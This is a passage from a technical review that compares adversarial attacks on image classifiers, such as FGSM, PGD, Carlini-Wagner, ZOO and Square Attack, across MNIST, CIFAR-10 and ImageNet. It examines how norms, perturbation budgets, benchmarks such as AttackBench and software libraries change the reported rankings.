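*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while attacks that use only the label need thousands. The first figure is consistent with Square Attack's median query counts of 24, 11 and 1 on its three ImageNet networks. The hardest images needed more queries, which raised the averages, and any wrong class counted as a success in those tests.

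*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (Xu, 2025) changes the NES formula for estimating gradients by weighting each random sample by an exponential of its score, so that the best samples dominate. The method starts with large noise to explore, then shrinks it as the search closes in. On ImageNet, with the least likely class as the target, which is a harder goal, it did better than other attacks that average over random noise.

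*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder, like AutoZOOM, but trains it on gradients instead of images. The gradients come from a different network that the attacker can download. Drawing random directions only from the autoencoder's compressed space reduced the median L2 norm of the bandit attack's perturbations on ImageNet networks from about 11 to between 2.7 and 4.1.

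Their theoretical argument is weaker than this result. They show that each gradient step lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes, at most 1,000 on ImageNet. But this space depends on the target network and changes with the image, so the attacker cannot compute it. The evidence that networks share useful directions therefore comes from the experiment. Exploiting those directions also requires a second network, which ZOO does not need.

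Query counts from different papers are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own networks, budgets and query limits. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) provides a framework for deciding which published success rates are comparable, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) runs 29 query-based attacks in one program on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The low counts come mostly from undefended networks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks that work without access to the target's parameters and found that even the most advanced struggled against simple adversarial training.

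## How the norm, the budget and the code change the ranking

The experimenter's choice of norm, perturbation budget, computation limit or software can change which of two attacks ranks higher, even when the network and the images stay the same.

### One classifier, two norms

The linear classifier from the discussion of FGSM, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a margin of 0.3, is small enough to work out exactly. In a linear model, the smallest perturbations that bring a margin $m$ down to zero have sizes

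$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \frac{m}{\sum_i |w_i|} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

To minimise the L-infinity size, the attacker changes all three values by the same amount, 0.3/3.5 or 0.086. To minimise the L2 size, the attacker changes them in proportion to their weights, by 0.114, 0.057 and 0.029. The L2 size is then 0.3/2.29, or 0.131. Making either perturbation slightly larger flips the label.

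| Perturbation | L-infinity size | L2 size | L-infinity budget of 0.1 | L2 budget of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for L-infinity | 0.086 | 0.148 | Succeeds | Too large |
| Best for L2 | 0.114 | 0.131 | Too large | Succeeds |

Each perturbation is optimal in its own norm but worse than the other in the other's norm. Comparing an L2 attack with an L-infinity attack by measuring both in L-infinity therefore favours the L-infinity attack.

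The mismatch puts the L2 attack at a greater disadvantage. In this example, the L-infinity solution is 13% longer than necessary in L2, while the L2 solution is 33% larger than necessary in L-infinity. The gap widens with more pixels. In a linear model with 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution, the L-infinity solution would be about 25% longer than necessary, but the L2 solution would be nearly three times as large as necessary. This is because the L2 solution changes the pixel with the largest weight most, and the largest of 3,072 weights is far above the average size.

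### Success with and without a size limit

A success rate of 100% means little if the perturbations can be any size, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. Testing without a limit is still useful for finding faults in the attack, since an attack that fails even then is probably not working properly. A success rate at a fixed budget measures how much damage the attack can do within that budget.

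Mahmood and Rathbun give the example of two score-based attacks on Inception-v3, citing success rates of 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, a minimum-norm attack (their own results table lists 98% for ZO-ADMM). These rates aren't directly comparable, because ZO-ADMM's includes every misclassified image, whereas Square Attack's includes only those within an L2 distance of 5 from the original. A fair comparison would apply the same limit to ZO-ADMM, which might still have the higher success rate.

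Their framework describes each published success rate by whether the label had to be wrong, whether queries were limited, and whether the size of the perturbation was limited. It lists Square Attack as having no query limit, although Andriushchenko and colleagues stopped it after 10,000 queries. The two success rates are therefore even less comparable than they appear in the framework.

Two results can also meet the same conditions but use different budgets. Mahmood and Rathbun's table includes P-RGF, an attack that combines queries with gradients from a second network. Under L2, P-RGF fooled Inception-v3 on 98.1% of images and Square Attack on 92.2%, but P-RGF had a budget of about 16.4 and Square Attack a budget of 5. When both had an L-infinity budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images and P-RGF on 97.3%, and Square Attack needed about a quarter as many queries.

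### Curves that cross

Instead of picking one budget, Biggio and Roli recommend using a security evaluation curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy at zero budget, and a stronger attack gives a lower curve. But the curves of two attacks can cross, so which attack is stronger can depend on the budget.

Suppose two attacks find these distances on four images that the network classifies correctly:

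| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With a budget of 1, attack A fools the classifier on two of four images and attack B on none. With a budget of 2, A still fools it on two, but B fools it on three. With a budget of 4 or more, both fool it on all four. A test at one budget could therefore accurately rank A first, B first or the two as tied.

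*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) found that the ranking of BIM and the momentum iterative attack, which adds a running average of past gradients to BIM, reversed on CIFAR-10 as the perturbation grew. Measured in L2, the momentum version fooled more images at smaller perturbation sizes and BIM fooled more at larger ones. The ranking reversed where both attacks already fooled nearly every image, so BIM's later lead concerns only the last few images. The paper also found reversals among attacks that use only the model's scores and among attacks that use only its labels. Most of the papers it surveyed compared attacks at one or a few perturbation sizes.

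To fix this, they divide the range of sizes into segments, keep the best result in each segment over several parameter settings, fit a polynomial through these points, and compare the areas under the fitted curves. The polynomial is the weak part, because fits below the fifth degree rose above 100% success and fell below zero. Anyone who has a distance for every image can plot the exact curve without smoothing.

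Keeping the best parameters for each segment is easier to justify. Wu and colleagues assume that attackers can practice on a simulation of the system and tune their method to the perturbation size they need. A test with default settings instead shows how an attack performs when someone installs it and runs it without tuning. The two approaches can rank the same attacks differently, particularly when one attack is much more sensitive to its settings than another.

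### The AttackBench score

*AttackBench*, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, also uses areas but measures each attack against the best result that any attack achieved. For every image, the program takes the smallest successful perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. These distances define an imaginary best attack, whose robust accuracy reaches zero at some budget $\varepsilon_0$. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of attack $a$ up to that budget, $A_*$ the area for the best attack, and $\rho(0)$ the model's accuracy on unaltered images. The score, which Cinà and colleagues call local optimality, is

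$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}, \qquad A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

An attack that always matches the best distance scores 1 (100%), and an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. The published formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ in place of $\rho(0)$. This must be a mistake, since the best attack's robust accuracy is zero at $\varepsilon_0$ by definition.

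The area under a curve is the average distance, with anything above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. The score can therefore be written without an integral, as a sum over the images that the model classifies correctly:

$$\xi_a = \frac{\sum_x \max(\varepsilon_0 - d_x,\, 0)}{\sum_x (\varepsilon_0 - d_x^*)}$$

Here $d_x$ is the distance that the attack found for image $x$, and $d_x^*$ is the smallest distance that any attack found. In the four-image example, the smallest distances are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 4 and the denominator is 3 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 8. The numerator is 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6 for attack A and 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6 for attack B. Both attacks score 75%, although A is better at a budget of 1 and B is better at a budget of 2. The curves are still worth looking at because a single score can't show that they cross.

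The score also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. If a third attack finds distances of 1, 1, 1 and 3, then $\varepsilon_0$ drops to 3 and the denominator becomes 6. Attack A now scores 67% and attack B 50%, although neither has changed. The hardest image, which sets $\varepsilon_0$, adds nothing to any attack's score.

### What AttackBench tested

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations from six software libraries and the attack inventors' own published code. Of these, 33 work in L-infinity, 42 in L2, 21 in L1 and 6 in L0. They ran all 102 against five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set of 10,000 images, and 35 of them against four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. They report 815 experiments, but their counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

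One of the CIFAR-10 networks is undefended. Two use forms of adversarial training, one has a defence that hides its gradients, and one has a certified defence, which comes with a proof that perturbations below a certain size cannot change the label on some images. The ImageNet set has one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. Each attack's final score, called global optimality, is its average score over the networks for one dataset and one norm.

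Every attack can use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark enforces this limit without editing the attacks' code by wrapping the network in a program that counts passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, so an attack isn't penalized if its code returns only its last image.

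Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need an extra search to give a distance for each image. In L-infinity, the search starts with a budget of 1/255. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it finds one budget that works and one that doesn't, then tries values in between. The search usually tries up to ten budgets per image, which leaves PGD about 100 steps per budget. FGSM needs only one gradient per budget.

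The table shows average scores on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, using one implementation of each attack. The passes are also averages.

| Attack | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted version | 97.6 | 629 | 584 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5 | 775 | 755 |
| BIM | 94.6 | 999 | 989 |
| PGD | 93.2 | 1,000 | 990 |
| FGSM | 62.9 | 40 | 20 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.5 | 1,321 | 640 |

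Auto-PGD leads even though Croce and Hein designed it for a fixed budget and the score is higher for smaller perturbations. Under L2 it tied for first at 92.9 with DDN, which searches directly for the smallest perturbation. A fixed-budget attack with a good search over budgets can therefore compete with attacks built to minimize the norm.

No attack had an average score of 100, so each sometimes missed a smaller perturbation that another attack found. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top attacks remove the effect of the gradient's length, either by taking its sign or by rescaling it, and that every first-placed attack shortens its steps as it runs. Shortening the steps helps, but a high score doesn't require it, since BIM normally uses a fixed step.

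### Why Carlini-Wagner scored no better than FGSM

Surprisingly, a long search for the smallest perturbation did slightly worse than a single step. The limit on passes explains only some of this.

Two libraries supply the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) and AdvLib. The published 62.5 matches the average of ART's results on the five networks. ART's code used between 1,913 and 1,997 passes per image, so it very probably hit the limit on passes before finishing. Only about a third of those were backward passes, which gave it roughly 650 gradients. The L-infinity version needs many more because it lowers its threshold for acceptable changes by only 10% at a time. Going from 1 to 1/255 takes 53 reductions, which leaves about a dozen gradients for each.

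AdvLib's version has almost the same average, 63.0, but it stopped on its own before the limit on all five networks. A higher limit would not by itself have helped, so the fault must lie in its code or its settings. Its scores range from 94.9 on one adversarially trained network to 0.6 on the other. It fooled the second network on every image after about 613 passes, but scored so low because its perturbations were very large. FGSM scored 62.1 on that network with 60 passes.

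The limit may still have affected those settings. Cinà and colleagues left almost every attack at its defaults, but they shortened Carlini-Wagner's schedule to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. Most versions of the attack normally take 10,000 steps for each value of $c$ they try, and the attack might behave differently with that schedule.

The Carlini-Wagner method can succeed with 2,000 passes. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, AdvLib's L2 version scored 96.0, compared with at most 45.5 for the L2 form of FGSM. The L-infinity result is therefore weak evidence against the method as a whole, because it comes from two programs for the less common version, one of which had too few passes while the other stopped too soon. A small change in scores could also change how they rank against FGSM, whose 62.9 lies between ART's 62.5 and AdvLib's 63.0.

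### The same attack from different libraries

On that undefended network, the choice of library alone can reverse the order of PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The table shows the AttackBench scores from four libraries. Counting perturbations of any size, all these attacks fooled the network on at least 99.5% of the images, so the scores differ because some attacks found smaller perturbations than others.

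| Library | PGD, L2 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | PGD, L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 78.5 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 61.0 |
| ART | 96.1 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 42.3 |
| Foolbox | 93.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | Not tested |
| TorchAttacks | 93.9 | 65.3 | 88.6 | Not tested |

In L2, Carlini-Wagner beats PGD by 17.5 points with AdvLib, but PGD beats Carlini-Wagner by 11.3 points with ART and by 28.6 with TorchAttacks. No library has the best code throughout. AdvLib has the highest PGD score of the four in L-infinity and the lowest in L2. FGSM scored 56.2 in L-infinity in all five libraries that offer it, presumably because there are few ways to code a single step differently.

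Some of these gaps have a known cause. ART's L2 version of Carlini-Wagner computes the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracts them, which takes two backward passes where one would do. TorchAttacks' version stopped after about 400 passes, a fifth of the number allowed. AdvLib's L2 version of PGD used nearly all its passes, as the other libraries' versions did, so its low score probably comes from a default setting such as the step size.

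Restarts caused a larger drop in score. ART runs Auto-PGD from five random starting points, whereas the original code and AdvLib use one. Extra restarts normally make an attack stronger, but when the number of passes is limited, they use up the passes before the search has tried smaller perturbation budgets. On the five CIFAR-10 networks, ART's Auto-PGD averaged 77.5 in L-infinity, against 97.5 for the original. In L1, the score fell from 90.9 to about 26.

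TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD failed when it received images in batches. It made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its 5.2% success rate on the undefended network was just the share of images that the network already misclassified. An experimenter who didn't notice the fault would have thought the network almost invulnerable. When Cinà and colleagues gave the attack one image at a time, it succeeded on every image and scored about as well as the original implementation.

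The detailed results give that failed run a score of 66, although the formula gives zero for an attack that changes nothing. Scores for attacks with many failures are therefore somewhat suspect. This problem does not affect the comparison of PGD and Carlini-Wagner on the undefended network, where nearly every attack run succeeded.

Cinà and colleagues also found errors that stop a program. For example, the original code for Brendel's boundary-following attack crashes if any image in the batch is still classified correctly after initialisation. A crash is easier to notice than a poor default, which still produces a plausible number.

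### One attack, two losses

The original Auto-PGD code ranked near the top on CIFAR-10 but did badly on ImageNet, scoring 39.1 in L-infinity and 36.2 in L2. AdvLib's version of the same attack scored 97.0 and 95.9. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version uses Croce and Hein's DLR loss by default.

DLR might work better because it can give a usable gradient when the network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Cross-entropy can also rise as probability spreads over many wrong classes, even if none of them becomes more likely than the true class.

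The loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation. BIM normally uses cross-entropy too, and Foolbox's version scored 98.0 in L-infinity on the same ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored slightly higher than AdvLib's version, 97.5 to 96.2. Cinà and colleagues compared two separate programs and did not report changing only the loss in one of them. That experiment would show how much of the 58-point gap comes from the loss rather than from other differences in the code.

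### The follow-up and newer leaderboards

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, draw practical lessons from the same 102 implementations and nine networks. They are concerned with certification, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a network that passes a test with a weak attack may fail against a better one. They name Auto-PGD, DDN, PDPGD and the L0 attack σ-zero as consistently good. They also advise testers to check an attack's code before relying on it, and cite the drop from 90.9 to 26 for ART's Auto-PGD without mentioning that it happened in L1. The drop was 20 points in L-infinity, the more common norm for such tests.

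Cinà and colleagues now distribute AttackBench as a Python package with an online leaderboard. The package includes at least one attack missing from the original study, SuperDeepFool. Adding an attack doesn't require running the old ones again, because the program stores their distances and recalculates the scores. But as in the four-image example, a new entry can change the order of the existing ones, so a leaderboard score should be cited with its date.

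ZOO has no AttackBench score because the benchmark covers only attacks that use the network's own gradients. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) compares attacks that work without those gradients, building adversarial examples on several substitute networks and then refining them with queries to the target. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the queries added little or nothing, contrary to earlier papers' claims.

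## Measured strength on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Published tests usually compare only two or three of the four attacks, and the tests differ in norm, goal and settings. The ranking on each dataset therefore has to be based on several tests, some fairer than others. The networks are undefended unless stated otherwise.

### Aiming at a chosen class

Carlini and Wagner compared the L-infinity version of their attack with targeted versions of FGSM and BIM. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the first 1,000 test images, using one small convolutional network for each dataset. On ImageNet they attacked 1,000 images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. For FGSM and BIM they searched for the smallest budget that worked on each image, so that a badly chosen budget couldn't weaken either attack. They counted a perturbation of any size as a success if the network gave the image the target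 label.

The table shows the mean L-infinity size of the successful perturbations when the target was a random wrong class, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| BIM | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.010 (99%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

The attacks rank in the same order on all three datasets, but the gaps between them change. BIM's perturbations are about 19% larger than Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST, 8% larger on CIFAR-10 and roughly two thirds larger on ImageNet. FGSM's results change most. On ImageNet it succeeds for 2% of the images, and for the other 98%, at no budget did its single step reach the chosen class.

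Carlini and Wagner conclude that as the learning task gets harder, earlier attacks get worse and theirs gets better. The ImageNet column supports this, but FGSM succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, the easier task. Carlini and Wagner also warn that results from different models are not directly comparable.

They then attacked every wrong class and recorded the easiest one for each image, which amounts to an untargeted attack. The ImageNet column gives their untargeted results.

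| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.22 (100%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| BIM | 0.14 (100%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |

Here the order reverses on CIFAR-10, where BIM needs a smaller change than Carlini-Wagner. This contradicts the paper's statement that its attacks found closer adversarial examples on every dataset. The difference in the mean is small, at 0.0014. Pixel values in an 8-bit image can change only in steps of 0.0039, so the difference would amount to one extra step on about a third of the images.

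The same limit probably explains the tie on ImageNet. One 8-bit step is about 0.004, and no attack that returns a storable image can change a pixel by less than that. The test therefore can't show which of the three attacks is strongest on ImageNet.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, repeated much of this experiment with networks of the same design. They tried all nine wrong classes for each of 1,000 images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine random targets for each of 100 images on ImageNet. With a random target, L-infinity FGSM succeeded 35% of the time on MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% on ImageNet, close to the earlier 42%, 51% and 2%.

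FGSM's rank on ImageNet depends heavily on whether the attack must produce a particular wrong class. It succeeded on every image when any wrong class counted, but Zhao and colleagues found that it reached at least one of nine targets, chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes, on only 20% of images.

In their test with random ImageNet targets, FGSM succeeded in only 1.5% of its attacks, probably on images that were already very close to the target class. This would explain why its mean L-infinity perturbation, which counts only successful attacks, was 0.0005, against 0.0128 for the iterative version.

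### The same contest in L2

Zhao and colleagues also compared L2 attacks, including their own new attack, which uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM splits the search into two simpler problems and solves them in turn. One keeps the perturbation small and the other makes the network give the target label. The table shows mean L2 norms and success rates for random targets.

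| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 3.284 (34.6%) | 1.157 (42.8%) | 6.823 (1%) |
| Ten gradient steps | 2.50 (99.9%) | 0.432 (100%) | 2.461 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.002 (100%) | 0.347 (100%) | 0.681 (100%) |
| ADMM | 1.873 (100%) | 0.337 (100%) | 0.568 (100%) |

The ten-step attack's perturbations are about 25% longer than Carlini-Wagner's on digits and CIFAR-10, and 3.6 times as long on ImageNet.

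The step size needlessly limited the ten-step attack. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so the attack could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps pointed in the same direction. PGD with more steps and a longer total path would probably come closer to Carlini-Wagner, so the factor of 3.6 is a poor estimate of the gap between them on ImageNet.

ADMM's lead over Carlini-Wagner was 6% on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues also report a 19% lead for the hardest ImageNet targets. Carlini-Wagner succeeded on all of those targets but ADMM on only 97%, so ADMM's mean leaves out some of the most difficult cases.

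### One step against many at the same budget

Li and colleagues tested FGSM and PGD as untargeted attacks with fixed L-infinity budgets on the full 10,000-image test sets. Their MNIST network has two convolutional layers, and their CIFAR-10 network is a standard VGG-16. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran the same comparison on another small MNIST network, trained for only two passes through the data.

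| Network | Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Li and colleagues (98.58% unattacked) | 0.1 | 75.98% | 69.42% |
| | 0.2 | 17.66% | 6.47% |
| | 0.3 | 2.63% | 0.02% |
| MNIST, Hummel and colleagues (98.63% unattacked) | 0.1 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| | 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| | 0.2 | 27.89% | 6.02% |
| | 0.3 | 1.72% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues (93.34% unattacked) | 0.01 | 56.46% | 5.71% |
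| | 0.02 | 50.85% | 0.12% |
| | 0.03 | 47.61% | 0.01% |

PGD is ahead in every row, so the ranking is the same across the datasets. The size of its lead varies, but comparing the datasets at their largest budgets exaggerates how much. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, both attacks fool almost every image, so the lead has to be small.

A fairer comparison uses budgets at which PGD leaves about the same accuracy, which is roughly 6% at 0.2 on both MNIST networks and at 0.01 on the CIFAR-10 network. At these budgets, FGSM leaves accuracy 11 and 22 percentage points higher than PGD does on the MNIST networks, and 51 points higher on the CIFAR-10 network. Taking only a single step therefore weakens the attack more on CIFAR-10, but the gap also differs between the two MNIST networks, so the dataset may not explain all of the difference.

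FGSM's results on CIFAR-10 are also good evidence that it overshoots. PGD leaves 5.71% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, so at least 94% of the images are either already misclassified or have an adversarial example within that budget. FGSM leaves 47.61% accuracy even with three times that budget. On Li and colleagues' MNIST network, by contrast, FGSM with a budget of 0.3 lowers accuracy more than PGD with 0.2.

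The settings used by Hummel and colleagues are fair enough to establish the order. Their PGD used 20 steps of 0.01, too few to move a pixel value by the full budget of 0.3. PGD still won, so the test understates its lead at that budget. At a budget of 0.15, five sets of random starting points gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, so the choice of starting points doesn't explain the 28-point gap there. At the smallest budget, 0.02, the attacks were nearly tied, with accuracies of 97.67% and 97.58%.

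In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner against five kinds of network, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They conclude that an attacker should choose an attack that suits the network and then tune the attack's settings.

Their measures were accuracy, misclassification rate and F1-score, which combines two kinds of classification error. Comparing the misclassification rates of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner with those of FGSM and PGD is fair only if the experimenter applies the same limit on perturbation size to all four attacks.

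### ZOO after 500 iterations

Li and colleagues also ran ZOO and Square Attack on the same kinds of network, using 300 random images from each test set. The table gives the remaining accuracy after a given number of iterations.

| Dataset | Attack | Unattacked | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ZOO | 99.33% | 99.33% | 99.33% | 99.00% |
| | Square Attack | 99.33% | 73.33% | 34.00% | 16.67% |
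| CIFAR-10 | ZOO | 93.67% | 93.67% | 90.33% | 76.67% |
| | Square Attack | 93.67% | 84.67% | 70.67% | 54.33% |

Square Attack performs best on both datasets. After 500 iterations, its lead is 82 points on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-10. ZOO's fall from 99.33% to 99.00% on MNIST corresponds to a single image.

In the original experiments by Chen and colleagues, however, untargeted ZOO fooled both networks on every image. Those experiments allowed 3,000 iterations for each value of $c$ on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. A limit of 500 is a larger reduction for MNIST, which fits with ZOO's better result on CIFAR-10 under that limit.

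A short run may not be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' description of the test doesn't give the number of pixel values that ZOO changed in each iteration, the value of $c$, or a limit on the size of the perturbation. These details matter a great deal:

- If ZOO changed 128 values at a time, as in the original, 500 iterations would update every MNIST value about 82 times. That should fool the network on more than one image unless $c$ was too low.
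- If ZOO changed one value at a time, 500 iterations would leave at least 284 of the 784 MNIST values untouched.
- If a success also had to stay within a distance limit, some images that ZOO had pushed across the boundary could still count as failures.

Any of these would mean that the 99% figure reflects the settings rather than what ZOO can eventually achieve. It is good evidence that a short ZOO run can be useless, but it doesn't contradict the original 100%.

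Over 500 iterations, Square Attack makes about 500 queries and ZOO at least 1,000, so the query counts favor Square Attack on speed whichever setting Li and colleagues used. The comparison can't rank the attacks by final perturbation size.

### DeepFool overtakes Carlini-Wagner

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attack uses only the network's final label. It starts from an image that the network gets wrong and takes random steps along the decision boundary, keeping those that bring it closer to the original image. They compared it with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in untargeted attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the networks Carlini and Wagner had designed.

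Their score is the median squared perturbation, averaged over the values in the image. The table converts it to the L2 norm.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.74 | 0.277 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.134 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.31 | 0.152 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.131 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

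In this test, both the order of the attacks and the gaps between them change with the dataset. Carlini-Wagner ranks first on MNIST but third on CIFAR-10 and on all three ImageNet networks. DeepFool ranks first on the ImageNet networks. Even the Boundary Attack, which has no access to gradients or scores, beats Carlini-Wagner everywhere except on MNIST.

FGSM comes last everywhere, partly because the score measures L2 distance, while FGSM uses its full L-infinity budget. For the easiest MNIST targets, Zhao and colleagues found that the L-infinity version of FGSM needed a mean L2 norm of 4.04, compared with 2.245 for the L2 version. The L2 version would probably still have come last here, but by a much smaller margin.

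Carlini-Wagner ended at a worse answer despite a long search. On ResNet-50 it used about 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes per image, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward. The likely cause is its settings, all of which Brendel and colleagues left at their defaults.

The reversal also disappears in targeted attacks. In those, Carlini-Wagner beat the Boundary Attack on all three networks tested, with median L2 norms of 1.94 against 2.26 on MNIST, 0.30 against 0.32 on CIFAR-10, and 0.93 against 1.22 on VGG-19.

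These results cast doubt on part of the original case for Carlini-Wagner. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool and reported that it had mean L2 norms of 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on Inception-v3, against 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for their own attack. Brendel and colleagues used the DeepFool code from the Foolbox library and got a similar norm on MNIST, but their norms were about a sixth as large on CIFAR-10 and just over an eighth as large on Inception-v3.

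A few very large perturbations could raise a mean without affecting a median, which may explain some of this. But Matyasko and Chau also report means, and on another CIFAR-10 network theirs was only 0.27 for DeepFool, compared with 0.21 for Carlini-Wagner. The first DeepFool code was probably weak on colour images, and Carlini-Wagner's lead on CIFAR-10 may be real but much smaller than the first paper implied.

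### PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on 1,000 images each

Matyasko and Chau tested 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They measured robust accuracy at five budgets for each norm. Their summary mixes undefended and adversarially trained networks, so the table below averages the five L2 results for the undefended network alone.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
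|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 34.6% | 47.9% | 40.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 30.0% | 40.2% | 54.4% |
| PGD | 29.4% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| DDN | 29.3% | 39.4% | 27.8% |
| FAB | 29.3% | 38.7% | 29.8% |
| PDPGD | 28.5% | 37.8% | 26.6% |

PGD beats Carlini-Wagner by no more than about a point on the two small datasets. On Restricted ImageNet the gap widens to 26 points, and Carlini-Wagner falls behind even DeepFool.

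The comparison was uneven. Matyasko and Chau chose PGD's step size from seven options and its loss from two at every budget, but they fixed Carlini-Wagner's learning rate at 0.01. To save time on ImageNet, they also cut Carlini-Wagner from 10,000 iterations per value of $c$ to 1,000.

The shorter runs can't be the whole reason for the collapse. Carlini-Wagner also ran for 1,000 iterations on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, where its mean perturbations were within 3% of DDN's. On the undefended network, they were almost twice as long as DDN's, 0.75 against 0.40.

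The learning rate is a likely cause. At 0.01, Adam's first update changes a mid-grey pixel value by about 0.005. If all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image moved that far, the perturbation would have an L2 norm of 1.9, almost five times the norm DDN needed. On MNIST the same update gives a norm of at most 0.14, well below the typical distance of 1.0. Fooling the adversarially trained ImageNet networks took perturbations of about 2.3 and 3.6, so a first step of 1.9 would do less harm there.

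If this is right, a smaller learning rate would close much of the gap, and the last-place ranking is weak evidence about the method itself. An attacker who runs the attack with the learning rate used in the test would still get the poor result.

### The runner-up changes with the dataset and the norm

PDPGD, Matyasko and Chau's own attack, had the lowest average accuracy on the undefended networks for every dataset and norm they tested. They observe that the second-best attack varies. Averaging their five budgets for the undefended networks gives these runners-up:

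| Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | PGD | FAB | PGD |
| L2 | DDN | FAB | DDN |
| L1 | FAB | Brendel's boundary-following attack | EAD |
| L0 | PGD | CornerSearch | Brendel's boundary-following attack |

EAD extends Carlini-Wagner by also penalising the L1 norm. CornerSearch looks for a few influential pixels using only the model's scores. Brendel's attack here is the gradient-based successor to the Boundary Attack.

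Several of these changes are so small that a different sample of test images could easily reverse them. In L2 on MNIST, DDN, FAB and PGD are within 0.14 percentage points of one another, or fewer than two images in 1,000. In L-infinity on CIFAR-10, FAB leads PGD by about three images.

The gaps between attacks are larger under L0. PGD leads the next attack by about four points on MNIST, CornerSearch leads by about three on CIFAR-10, and Brendel's attack leads by about ten on Restricted ImageNet. The leader changed between CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet because CornerSearch needed too much memory to run on ImageNet.

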